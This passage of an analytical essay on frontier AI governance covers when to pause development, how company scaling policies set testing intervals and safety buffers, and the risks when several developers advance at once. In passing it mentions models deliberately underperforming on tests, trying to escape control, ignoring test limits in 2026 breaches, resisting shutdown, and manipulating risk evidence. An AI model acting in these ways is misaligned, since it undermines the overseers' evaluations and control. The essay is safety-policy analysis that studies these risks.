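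The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when haste is most dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. Gan finds that an early pause is best if research is equally productive throughout and its results carry over fully to later systems. Tripling the productivity of research by the end of the period doesn't change this. But if half of the knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2. That pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends largely on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones.

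Pauses also affect the size of the next step. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months even while development is paused, so after a year the developer has four times as much. Even if researchers learn nothing, an early 12-month pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This assumes that the danger of an advance depends only on how long it lasts, not on its speed. A developer that used the extra compute to take a single step two doublings larger than planned could lose this benefit and face a higher risk than if it had not paused. A rule that requires a wait should therefore also limit the size of the step that follows.

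### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Regulators may want to promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for them to keep both promises.

In the scenario, the ceiling for all companies together is 0.0492 a month, which means a 4.8% monthly chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute going to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows at most 12 months of delay, so 30 months are available. If research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet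 both the ceiling and the deadline.

Even this much productivity may not be enough, because the calculation includes no compute for building the stronger systems. Gan also describes a policy that works at a productivity of 0.69 or more. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then follows the original development schedule a year late, which takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and puts the rest into safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers also go without any service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Gan's results don't show whether any policy can keep both promises at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

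These thresholds are multiples of a research productivity that comes from two guesses, so a regulator can't use them directly. They do show which promise would be broken. If research is only half as productive as the fitted value, a developer that slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling finishes 25 months late instead of 12. At a quarter of the fitted value, it finishes 52 months late. A regulator that insists on the deadline has to accept more danger.

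The ceiling also allows a high cumulative risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month, sustained for 30 months, would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan suggests a budget for the cumulative hazard instead. This would suit a developer that advances in steps, since the risk of every step would count against the same total.

### The pacing proposals and the rival's lead

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. According to Gan, Amodei argued that a slowdown could gain a year or two, and that safety researchers get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. If so, waiting is more useful now than before. But nobody has measured how much this improvement reduces the hazard,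 and Gan's thresholds require that measurement.

The AI Futures Project published four options in August:

- A temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.
- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
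- A cap on each company's risk, such as 1% a month, with independent assessors estimating the risk in advance.

None of these directly limits the size of a step. The first two limit the pace, and their effect on danger depends on what researchers achieve in the extra time. Gan calculates that if safety researchers made no progress, minimum shares strict enough to cause a year's delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule on older models that caused the same delay would raise it by 16.8 points, because it would add most of the time late in the period, when the systems in use are most dangerous.

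The nine-month rule imposes a wait at an important point, since each model would spend nine months in testing or use before it could help build its successors. Nine months is more than twice the longest lag in the two incidents of 2026, so a company would have a fair chance of discovering bad behaviour first. But the company could still use older models to help train stronger ones in the meantime.

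The risk cap comes closest to what a developer needs when choosing a step, because it would allow even a long step if there were strong evidence that it was safe, and forbid even a short one without such evidence. But it also depends most on judgement, and the AI Futures Project itself warns that companies would press the assessors to report low risks. A risk of 1% a month also adds up to 26% for each company over 30 months.

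The main objection to all of these proposals is that a developer or country that waits may lose its lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That may extend the lead, but the lead would still limit how long a developer could wait. The group would also let the US government relax its risk cap if China accelerated, and the cap would then give the least protection when competition was most intense.

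An individual company has even less freedom to wait, since its domestic competitors could overtake it too. OpenAI says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. If such an agreement held, which depends on the incentives to race, developers could wait longer.

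Until then, a developer with a deadline must choose between long waits and small steps. In the 30 months of Gan's scenario, a developer that waited 7.2 months after each step could fit in only four waits, so it would have to cover the whole distance in about five steps. If it could cut the average discovery lag from three months to two weeks, it would need to wait only about five weeks each time and could divide the same distance into about 25 steps.

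## What intervals have AI companies set, and what does a multiple of effective compute measure?

In 2023 and 2024, three AI companies set a maximum increase in effective compute between two rounds of dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, OpenAI a twofold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one. All three later dropped the number and stopped using effective compute, the most obvious unit for such a limit.

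### Fourfold, twofold and sixfold

Anthropic (2023) set the first of these intervals in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below, and required tests to show whether a model was nearing the next level. Anthropic promised to run these tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

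Anthropic explained that a developer that means to stop short of a threshold may overshoot it, because companies train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and thorough tests are slow. Testing at regular intervals limits the overshoot. Anthropic didn't explain why the interval should be fourfold rather than threefold or fivefold. It said higher levels of risk might call for tests at every doubling, which is consistent with the square-root rule that greater harm justifies smaller steps.

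OpenAI adopted the doubling three months later in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It committed to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI gave no reason for the figure and did not define effective compute.

One of the draft's example scenarios shows why OpenAI did not rely on the doubling alone. An OpenAI team discovers a much more effective way to prompt its models and forecasts that, with this technique, a model still in training will reach the highest level of cyber risk within six months. Because the discovery uses no training compute, a rule based only on multiples would not prompt a new test.

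Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 had the longest interval. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It said it would design its tests to leave an adequate safety buffer, but did not give the size of the buffer or a reason for the sixfold interval.

The three intervals are 1, 2 and 2.6 doublings of effective compute. The companies were building similar models and worried about similar dangers, so the spread suggests that the numbers came more from judgement and convenience than from measurement of risk.

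### What the safety buffer has to cover

Only Anthropic put a number on its safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below the warning point, and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next test. That leaves it a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the level of concern. Anthropic said it had made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely during testing.

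The buffer also has to cover anything the tests fail to draw out of the model. With everything in doublings, a developer needs

b ≥ d + rt + e

where b is the buffer, d the interval between tests, r the developer's speed in doublings per month, t the number of months a round of tests takes, and e the amount by which the tests understate the model. Anthropic's buffer was 2.58 doublings and its interval was 2. That left 0.58 doublings for both the delay and the understatement.

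This buffer is narrow. Suppose a company spends four months training a model with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor, at a steady rate and with unchanged methods. The model reaches four times its predecessor's effective compute after one month. If testing takes another month while training continues, the model's effective compute will have doubled by the time the results arrive, but the buffer allows only 0.58 of a doubling. To stay within it, the testers would have to finish in two weeks and miss nothing. Pausing training during the tests would solve the problem of delay, but the company would have to leave expensive chips idle or move them to other work.

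Improvements made after the main training run also use up part of the buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes an informal estimate that these improvements are equivalent to tripling effective compute each year. At that rate, three months of improvements are equivalent to a 1.3-fold increase. Combined with a fourfold increase from training, this gives a 5.3-fold increase, which is within the sixfold buffer. Six months of improvements are equivalent to a 1.7-fold increase, which brings the total to 6.9-fold and exceeds the buffer. The 2023 policy was therefore only just consistent with Anthropic's later estimate, and only because it required tests every three months.

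The developer must also place the alarm correctly. Setting it a factor of six below a threshold that no model has reached requires predicting how test scores will change over the next 2.6 doublings. The buffer is the width of the warning band that the developer hopes its tests provide. If the tests detect the danger only one doubling before the threshold, the real buffer is one doubling, even if the policy specifies a factor of six.

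Anthropic planned for errors in both directions. If an alarm came too early, the company would analyse the risk and write new tests before continuing. If a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. It would then revise the policy, for instance by testing more often. A company can correct its interval this way after a small overshoot in misuse risk, but not after a catastrophe.

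### How the fixed numbers disappeared

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer first. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, split testing into two stages. In the first, a quick preliminary check, Anthropic determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. A model that met either of two criteria went on to a full assessment. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, now judged by automated tests in risk-relevant fields. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect.

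Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Each stop was a greater burden than the policy had allowed for, and under the square-root rule a greater burden per stop justifies a longer interval. Anthropic also replaced the numerical buffer with informal forecasts of how further training and research would change a model's results before the next round of tests. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

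Only the first reason supports a longer interval. If a developer knows less than it thought about how early its alarm will sound, it should test more often.

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval through two minor revisions in 2025. Version 2.2 also let a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, set a smaller interval when a model was just below a threshold and the next safeguards weren't ready. This roughly follows the rule in safe exploration that steps should shrink near the limit. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would not train any other model of equal or greater capability until that security was in place, so the permitted step fell to zero.

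Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite from February, sets no fixed multiple of effective compute that triggers tests. Instead, every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it describes its models' capabilities and safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is justified. None of the four smaller revisions made by July restored the multiple.

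Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, two events also require an analysis between Risk Reports. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than all the models whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy doesn't define "significantly" in numbers. These rules govern when the company must report, and it may well test more often. But the policy no longer limits how far a model can advance between rounds of tests.

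In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its draft with a revised *Preparedness Framework* that no longer calls for an assessment at each doubling of effective compute. It calls for one when OpenAI plans to release a frontier model, when an agent used only inside the company substantially advances the frontier, or when a major change in how people can use an existing model makes the last assessment out of date. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, is in charge of recommending safeguards. OpenAI also described a growing set of automated evaluations, with deeper studies by experts to check that they measure the right things. Automation reduces the work each assessment takes, so it could support smaller steps, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to taking them.

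DeepMind had dropped its sixfold interval by September 2025. In that month's version of its framework, DeepMind promises to test its most powerful models regularly and says it may test more often if progress speeds up. The tests should trigger an alert if a model might reach a threshold before the next tests. This is a sound definition of a buffer, but outsiders can't check the buffer without knowing the interval.

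European rules also leave the choice of interval to companies. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to run lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life and to justify the points they choose. They may define these by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, compute used at run time or the tools a model can use. They must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines when duties begin, but it does not limit the size of the next step in scaling.

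| Policy | Fixed multiple of effective compute | Other events that prompt tests or a new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 (draft) | 2x | Major algorithmic breakthrough, or any non-trivial change in capability |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
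| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Release of a frontier model, or a major change in capability or use |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | None | Points chosen and justified by each company |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | Regular tests, or an exceptional rise in capability |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Three to six months, or a model the company judges significantly more capable or riskier |

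None of the later policies in the table keeps a fixed multiple as a trigger, but regular testing remains common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in 2025 and found that nine included requirements for how often to test, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

### How long does a fourfold step take?

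To compare the old multiples with the new deadlines, we have to convert one into the other. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a step that multiplies it by M takes

12 × ln M / ln G months

If the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The next table applies the formula to this case, to a case with faster algorithmic progress, and to an estimate Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic put average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements after the main training run.

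| Growth in effective compute per year | 2x takes | 4x takes | 6x takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (compute 5x, algorithms 3x) | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30-fold (compute 5x, algorithms 6x) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 35-fold (Anthropic's estimate) | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 300-fold (compute 5x, algorithms 60x) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a company that tests every three months will usually test well before its effective compute has grown fourfold or sixfold, so the calendar rules in Anthropic's and DeepMind's policies were often stricter than the multiples. When Anthropic moved to six months in 2024, its calendar rule became about as strict as its multiple. Its present range of three to six months corresponds to steps of about 2x to 3.9x, so dropping the multiple changes little at this rate of growth.

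These are averages for the industry over a year. An individual company's progress comes in bursts, because compute accumulates quickly during training runs and not at all between them. Under the fourfold rule, a model with sixteen times its predecessor's effective compute needed one test partway through training and another at the end. A company that reports only every six months could finish such a model between two reports.

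The last row of the table uses the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and tests every 6.1 months, expecting each step to be fourfold. The step would actually be 5.7-fold if algorithms improved sixfold a year, and more than 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, if they improved sixtyfold. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would have covered this mistake only if algorithms improved by less than about 6.6-fold a year and the tests were instant and missed nothing.

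A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring its own models instead of multiplying together other people's estimates of compute and algorithms. In 2023 Anthropic proposed to track a model's average error in predicting unseen text, and to calculate how much compute the older method would have needed to reach the same error. By 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of data relevant to the dangers, such as programming and science.

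But the measured multiple still depends on the size of the models compared, since the gain from a better algorithm varies with model size. It also depends on the choice of data. A company that trains its next model mostly on computer code may see a fourfold gain on programming and hardly any on biology. Averaging the two would understate the step towards a dangerous cyber capability. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with something better.

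### What training compute leaves out

Language models used to gain most of their ability from pretraining, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. Companies now also rely on reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. The likely reason is that OpenAI focused more on reinforcement learning, where extra compute produced larger gains.

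GPT-5 used less raw training compute than GPT-4.5, so no multiple of that measure would have prompted a test. Effective compute is meant to correct for this by also counting improvements in methods. But Anthropic's 2025 definition compares pretrained models, and the company planned to track effective compute during pretraining. Gains from reinforcement learning fell under the six-month rule instead. That rule eventually triggers a test, but it doesn't limit how large the gains can be.

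Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a lot with little compute. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if someone could make it dangerous by spending less than 1% of its training cost on further work. It thought that an attacker with this budget could almost certainly undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A 1% increase in compute is about a seventieth of a doubling, which is far too small on its own to trigger a test if tests are required every two doublings.

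A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute when it runs, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, twenty attempts will include at least one success 88% of the time. This is a large gain in capability without further training for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, as attackers often can when breaking into a computer.

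The software around a model also affects its performance. Suppose a model completes 40% of the tasks in a cyber test with a standard set-up, and 60% with one that better manages the information in the model's context. If each doubling of effective compute normally adds 10 percentage points, the better set-up raises the score as much as two doublings would, with no change to the model or its training.

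The higher score is more relevant for a safety test, because users and attackers will look for the best set-up they can find, though the standard set-up may be fairer for comparing different companies' models. If the developer tests only with the standard set-up, the term e in the buffer is two doublings, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer, about 2.58 doublings, left only 0.58 of a doubling for understatement and delay together.

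Wider access can increase danger even if the system's capability stays the same. Anterola and colleagues model expected harm from misuse as the harm expected when a model is available through a public service, multiplied by a factor for how it is released. The factor is below 1 for vetted users and can be above 1 if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Their values for this factor are assumptions, but the point doesn't depend on them. A developer that widens access to an old model may increase risk more than one that trains a new model and restricts access to it.

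Compute is still a useful trigger for testing. A large increase in training compute is a good reason to expect a more capable model, and a company knows about the increase before training starts, so it can use a multiple of compute to decide when it must test. But the company can't conclude from a small increase that testing is unnecessary, because a small increase is not a good reason to expect a similar model.

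### Dates, scores and rates

A calendar rule avoids the measurement problem. Everyone can see whether six months have passed, and the rule covers new tools and reinforcement learning as well as larger training runs. But the step it allows depends on the speed of progress. At 35-fold growth per year, six months allows a nearly sixfold step. If the rate of progress doubled, so that one year brought two years' worth of growth, the same six months would allow a 35-fold step. A rule based on a multiple of effective compute fixes the size of the step and requires more frequent tests as progress accelerates, which is most valuable when AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

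OpenAI's 2023 draft illustrates this. It said that a model capable of fully autonomous research might, for instance, find and confirm a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. That discovery alone would double effective compute, and a doubling was the company's entire interval between tests at the time.

Another option is to define the step by a rise in measured capability. Anthropic's 2024 policy did this in part, using scores on automated tests to judge whether a model had made a fourfold advance. If those tests are run with good tools and a fully trained model, they detect gains that training compute doesn't measure. The developer has to keep running simple tests to know when the more demanding ones are due, but this is practical once the simple tests are automated.

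Test scores have limits too. Once a model scores close to 100%, the test can't measure further progress, so developers constantly need harder tests, and it is difficult to say whether ten points on the new test equal ten points on the old. Scores may also jump suddenly, or a model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Developers can reduce the jumps by scoring each part of a task. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which shows progress long before a model can complete the attack. They acknowledge that such a simulation still differs from a real attack.

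Several companies have also defined a danger by the speed of AI progress. They do this mainly for automated AI research, where the fear is that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check them. Anterola and colleagues propose a procedure in which an outside auditor could choose a measure of AI progress, work out its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They argue that a threshold of this kind already fits the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to support any common numerical threshold.

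Anthropic has had trouble defining its own threshold. In 2025 the threshold was a year in which effective compute grew as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024, or about a thousandfold. Version 3.0 kept this idea. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead compared progress with the rate the company would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. The policy now uses multiples only for this threshold, where they describe a year's progress, not the distance between two tests.

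The July revision added a second comparison, with the fastest progress Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic had considered a case in which AI systems do most of the research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of growth have slowed. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

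One difficulty is that effective compute can't be measured precisely enough for this purpose. With compute growing fivefold a year, published estimates of algorithmic progress put the growth of effective compute between 3.9 and 8.2 doublings a year. Observers already disagree about the current growth rate by more than the doubling of that rate that Anthropic is looking for. An auditor who uses one measure consistently can still see a change in trend, but two auditors using different measures might not agree that it has happened.

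Confirming a trend also takes time. One of OpenAI's April 2025 criteria for its highest level of self-improvement risk is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. If growth is normally fifteenfold a year, three months of confirmation at five times that speed would allow nearly five doublings, or about a thirtyfold step. OpenAI calls this criterion a lagging indicator and pairs it with an early one, a system that can do research better than leading scientists.

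A developer's rate of scaling is more useful for setting the interval between tests than for replacing it. A developer that wants to test at least once every two doublings of effective compute can divide two by the number of doublings per year to get the time between tests in years. At 3.9 doublings a year, it should test about every six months, and at twice that rate, about every three months. A rough estimate is enough, provided the developer uses the fastest plausible rate.

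### Arguing for each stretch of training

All of these triggers let training continue until a test finds something wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Requiring one reverses the burden of proof, because the developer may not proceed without it.

In 2024, Anthropic introduced a form of safety case for capability thresholds. It had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance. This meant identifying the likely routes to harm, running tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, trying as hard as a realistic attacker to draw those skills out, and forecasting how results might change before the next full assessment. If the company couldn't make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. In September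 2026, OpenAI made safety cases a condition for continuing training.

This approach can take into account everything that a multiple of compute misses, including reinforcement learning, tools and compute at run time. It can also adjust the step to the evidence. A developer could justify a long stretch of training if it had precise tests and a wide margin, but otherwise only a short one. Safe exploration methods use a formula to make this adjustment, but no formula is available for AI, so someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

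At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgement for Risk Reports. The policy requires a full review by outsiders only if the company's independent trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't assess the risk. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide. It also expects that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind such assessments, which would make the evidence suspect if those systems could manipulate it.

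Another problem with a safety case for training is that the system doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from the present model to a stronger one, and the argument gets weaker as the gap between them grows. A case that covers "the next model" without limiting how much stronger that model may be could allow a step of any size.

The case should therefore state its limits: the most effective compute it covers, how much reinforcement learning, which tools, how much compute at run time, and until what date. When the developer reached any of these limits, training would have to stop until there was a new case. Fixed intervals would still be useful as an outer bound. For example, a rule could say that no case lasts beyond a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months. Such a rule wouldn't identify where the danger lies, but it would stop a company from relying on an old argument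 for a much stronger system. An auditor with access to the training records could check compliance without judging the argument itself.

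## What happens to the margin when several developers step at once?

Several companies are close to the frontier and are taking their next steps at the same time. How this affects the margin depends on whether they share the same danger threshold, the same causes of mistakes, or the same level from which they measure their steps. The figures below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### One threshold, exact steps

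If all developers face the same threshold and each lands exactly where it aims, only the frontier matters, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If five developers at level 8 all take fourfold steps, they all reach level 10, and either all of them cross the threshold or none does. Under the even prior over levels 0 to 20, the chance of a crossing is 17%, the same as for one developer. A sixth developer that moves from level 5 to level 7 adds no risk, because others have already reached level 8 without crossing the threshold.

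Many developers follow behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If there is a single threshold, these followers add only state hazard while they stay behind the frontier.

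Extra developers can help. If the leader publishes its clean record at level 8, a follower at level 5 can go straight to 8 without any risk of crossing the threshold. Several developers may also discover slow harm sooner than one. If three of them run systems at the same level, search independently, and would each need three months on average to find the harm, the first will find it after one month on average. This helps the other two only if the first tells them.

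### Steps that miss their target

A developer that plans a fourfold step may get a threefold or a sixfold one, because it doesn't know how much new algorithms, reinforcement learning and better tools will add. Suppose the developers' errors are independent and normally distributed around the planned level. If they all face the same threshold, the largest error determines where the frontier ends up. *Expected values of normal order statistics* puts the average of the largest error at 0.56 standard deviations for two developers, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Every developer's margin shrinks by that distance, even if its own step went to plan. The unilateralist's curse arises in the same way, except that the errors are in judgement rather than in the size of the step.

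In the next table, all developers aim for level 10, the threshold is at 11, and the standard deviation is half a doubling.

| Developers | Average frontier | Chance that somebody crosses | Extra margin each needs to keep that chance at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 2.3% | None |
| 2 | 10.28 | 4.5% | 0.14 doublings |
| 5 | 10.58 | 10.9% | 0.30 doublings |
| 10 | 10.77 | 20.6% | 0.42 doublings |

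If five developers each planned a fourfold step, each would have to shorten it to about 3.2-fold to bring their total risk down to that of one developer taking the full step. This correction is modest, even though five developers raise the risk nearly fivefold, because large errors are rare and a little extra margin protects against most of them. The correction would be larger if extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

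The average largest error also rises slowly with the number of developers, reaching only 2.15 standard deviations with 39 of them. It is smaller if their errors share a source, such as a new training method that works better than expected. If half the variance of the errors is common to all developers, the average largest error among five falls from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.82. The common half still moves the frontier, but it would do so with a single developer too.

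### A separate threshold for each method

The threshold may instead depend on how a developer builds its systems. Two companies could train equally capable models with different data, rewards and safety techniques, and only one of the models might try to escape its developer's control. One company's clean record at level 10 would then be no evidence that another company's first model at that level is safe. Every company's step, including a follower's, would add to the total risk, since a catastrophe at any company harms everybody.

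If each of N developers takes a step with an independent risk p, the chance that at least one crosses its own threshold is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each take an independent 2% risk of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one crosses it is 9.6%. With ten developers, it is 18.3%. To hold the total at 2%, each of five developers may take a risk of only 0.4%. If the hazard is constant per doubling, each developer's permitted step also shrinks to a fifth. For example, if a fourfold step carries a 2% risk, each of the five may advance only 0.4 doublings, or about 1.3-fold.

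Five developers that share the allowance therefore raise the frontier by only 0.4 doublings, whereas one developer could have used the whole allowance to raise it by two doublings while the others stood still. When thresholds are separate, several companies exploring the same levels by different methods use up much of the allowance.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers two assumptions about how much hazard another company adds. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many companies there are. In the alternative, each company adds a fixed amount. Gan again assumes that three companies at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the alternative, five companies at the same pace would then have a 90% chance and a single company 37%. If one of the three stopped and the other two kept their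 pace, the chance would fall only to 60%. Gan uses the main version to isolate the effects of competition, not to estimate how a new company changes the danger.

### Dividing a ceiling

The same arithmetic applies to limits on danger over time. If three companies split Gan's ceiling of 4.92% a month equally, each gets about 1.6%. If two more companies reached the frontier, each share would fall to slightly under 1%.

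A separate cap on each company doesn't adjust to the number of companies. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% per company a month allows a total of about 3% with three companies and 5% with five under the same rule. A regulator that wants to limit the total has to lower each company's share whenever another company joins, or make the newcomer obtain part of an existing share.

Dividing the risk ceiling by the number of companies may be too strict. If all the companies face the same threshold and are at the same level, either all of them cross it or none do, so each could use the whole ceiling. But the regulator doesn't know how far the thresholds coincide, and the total risk can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, however they are related. Dividing the ceiling therefore keeps the total risk within it in every case, provided the individual estimates are right.

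Developers could also divide the margin unequally. A follower with weak systems may need little of its share, while a leader with better evidence of safety could use more.

### Do the companies' failures have common causes?

The real position probably lies between one threshold and five independent ones. Let h be the hazard of one developer's step and c the share of it that comes from a cause common to all. The total hazard for N equal steps is

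h × [c + (1 − c)N]

If half the hazard is common to all five developers, the bracket is 3, so together they are as dangerous as three independent developers. In the next table, each developer's risk is 2%.

| Share of hazard from a common cause | At least one of five crosses | At least one of ten crosses | All five cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 18.3% | About 3 in a billion |
| Half | 5.9% | 10.5% | 1% |
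| All | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When developers' failures share common causes, it is less likely that at least one developer will cross the danger threshold, but far more likely that all of them will. If one crossing is enough to end human control, the developers are better off when their failures coincide. If people can contain a failure at one company, independent failures are easier to deal with, because the other companies still have systems they can trust and staff who are free to help.

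Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the breaches of 2026. These failures plausibly have a common cause, since both companies train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. The strength of the evidence for one depends on how common such failures are. Suppose a common cause would make the second company's failure nearly certain once the first had occurred. If each company otherwise had a 10% chance of such a failure, the second failure would be about ten times as likely with a common cause as without one, but only twice as likely if each otherwise had a 50% chance. A disclosure at one company also prompts others to look for similar failures, so disclosures close together in time are weak evidence of a common cause.

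Even a confirmed common cause of these breaches would be weak evidence about catastrophic thresholds. Agents at two companies may both ignore the limits of a test because their training rewards results, yet differ in whether they would resist being shut down. I still expect c to be well above zero, because companies that build models in similar ways probably share some blind spots, and their safety tests may share them too. Five clean results from one kind of test may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

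### Leapfrogging

Even if developers share one threshold and size their steps exactly, the frontier can rise by much more than one step when they measure from each other's newest models. Suppose each level is a doubling, the frontier is at level 8, and three companies each follow a rule that allows a fourfold step beyond it. The first builds a model at level 10. The second learns of this and aims for 12, and the third aims for 14. If all three do this before anyone has test results, the frontier rises 64-fold in one round, although no company has broken its rule. With N developers each taking an M-fold step, the frontier can rise by a factor of M^N.

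At a constant hazard of 5% per doubling, the chance of crossing the threshold in that round is 26%, compared with 9.5% for one fourfold step. A crossing is also likely to be worse. If the threshold is at 9.5 doublings, the first company overshoots by half a doubling and the third by 4.5, so people might be able to contain the first system but not the third. Warnings also help less. With a warning band of one doubling, a frontier that moves six doublings between results skips the band 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a single fourfold step.

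This problem disappears if each developer counts from its own last tested model. Three companies at levels 8, 7 and 6 can then reach 10, 9 and 8, so the frontier rises only fourfold. The multiples that AI companies once wrote into their policies were counted this way. The disadvantage is that a company at level 4 has to stop and test at level 6 before going on to 8, even if the leader has already tested both levels and found them safe. If each developer has its own threshold, those stops are worthwhile, because the leader's results don't show that the follower's models are safe.

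Compute also limits how far companies can leapfrog each other. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a 64-fold rise takes about 18 months. The three companies could manage it in one short round only if they had saved up a great deal of compute or made unusually large improvements to their methods. The 64-fold round is a worst case under the rule, and ordinary leapfrogging is slower.

### When total use is the danger

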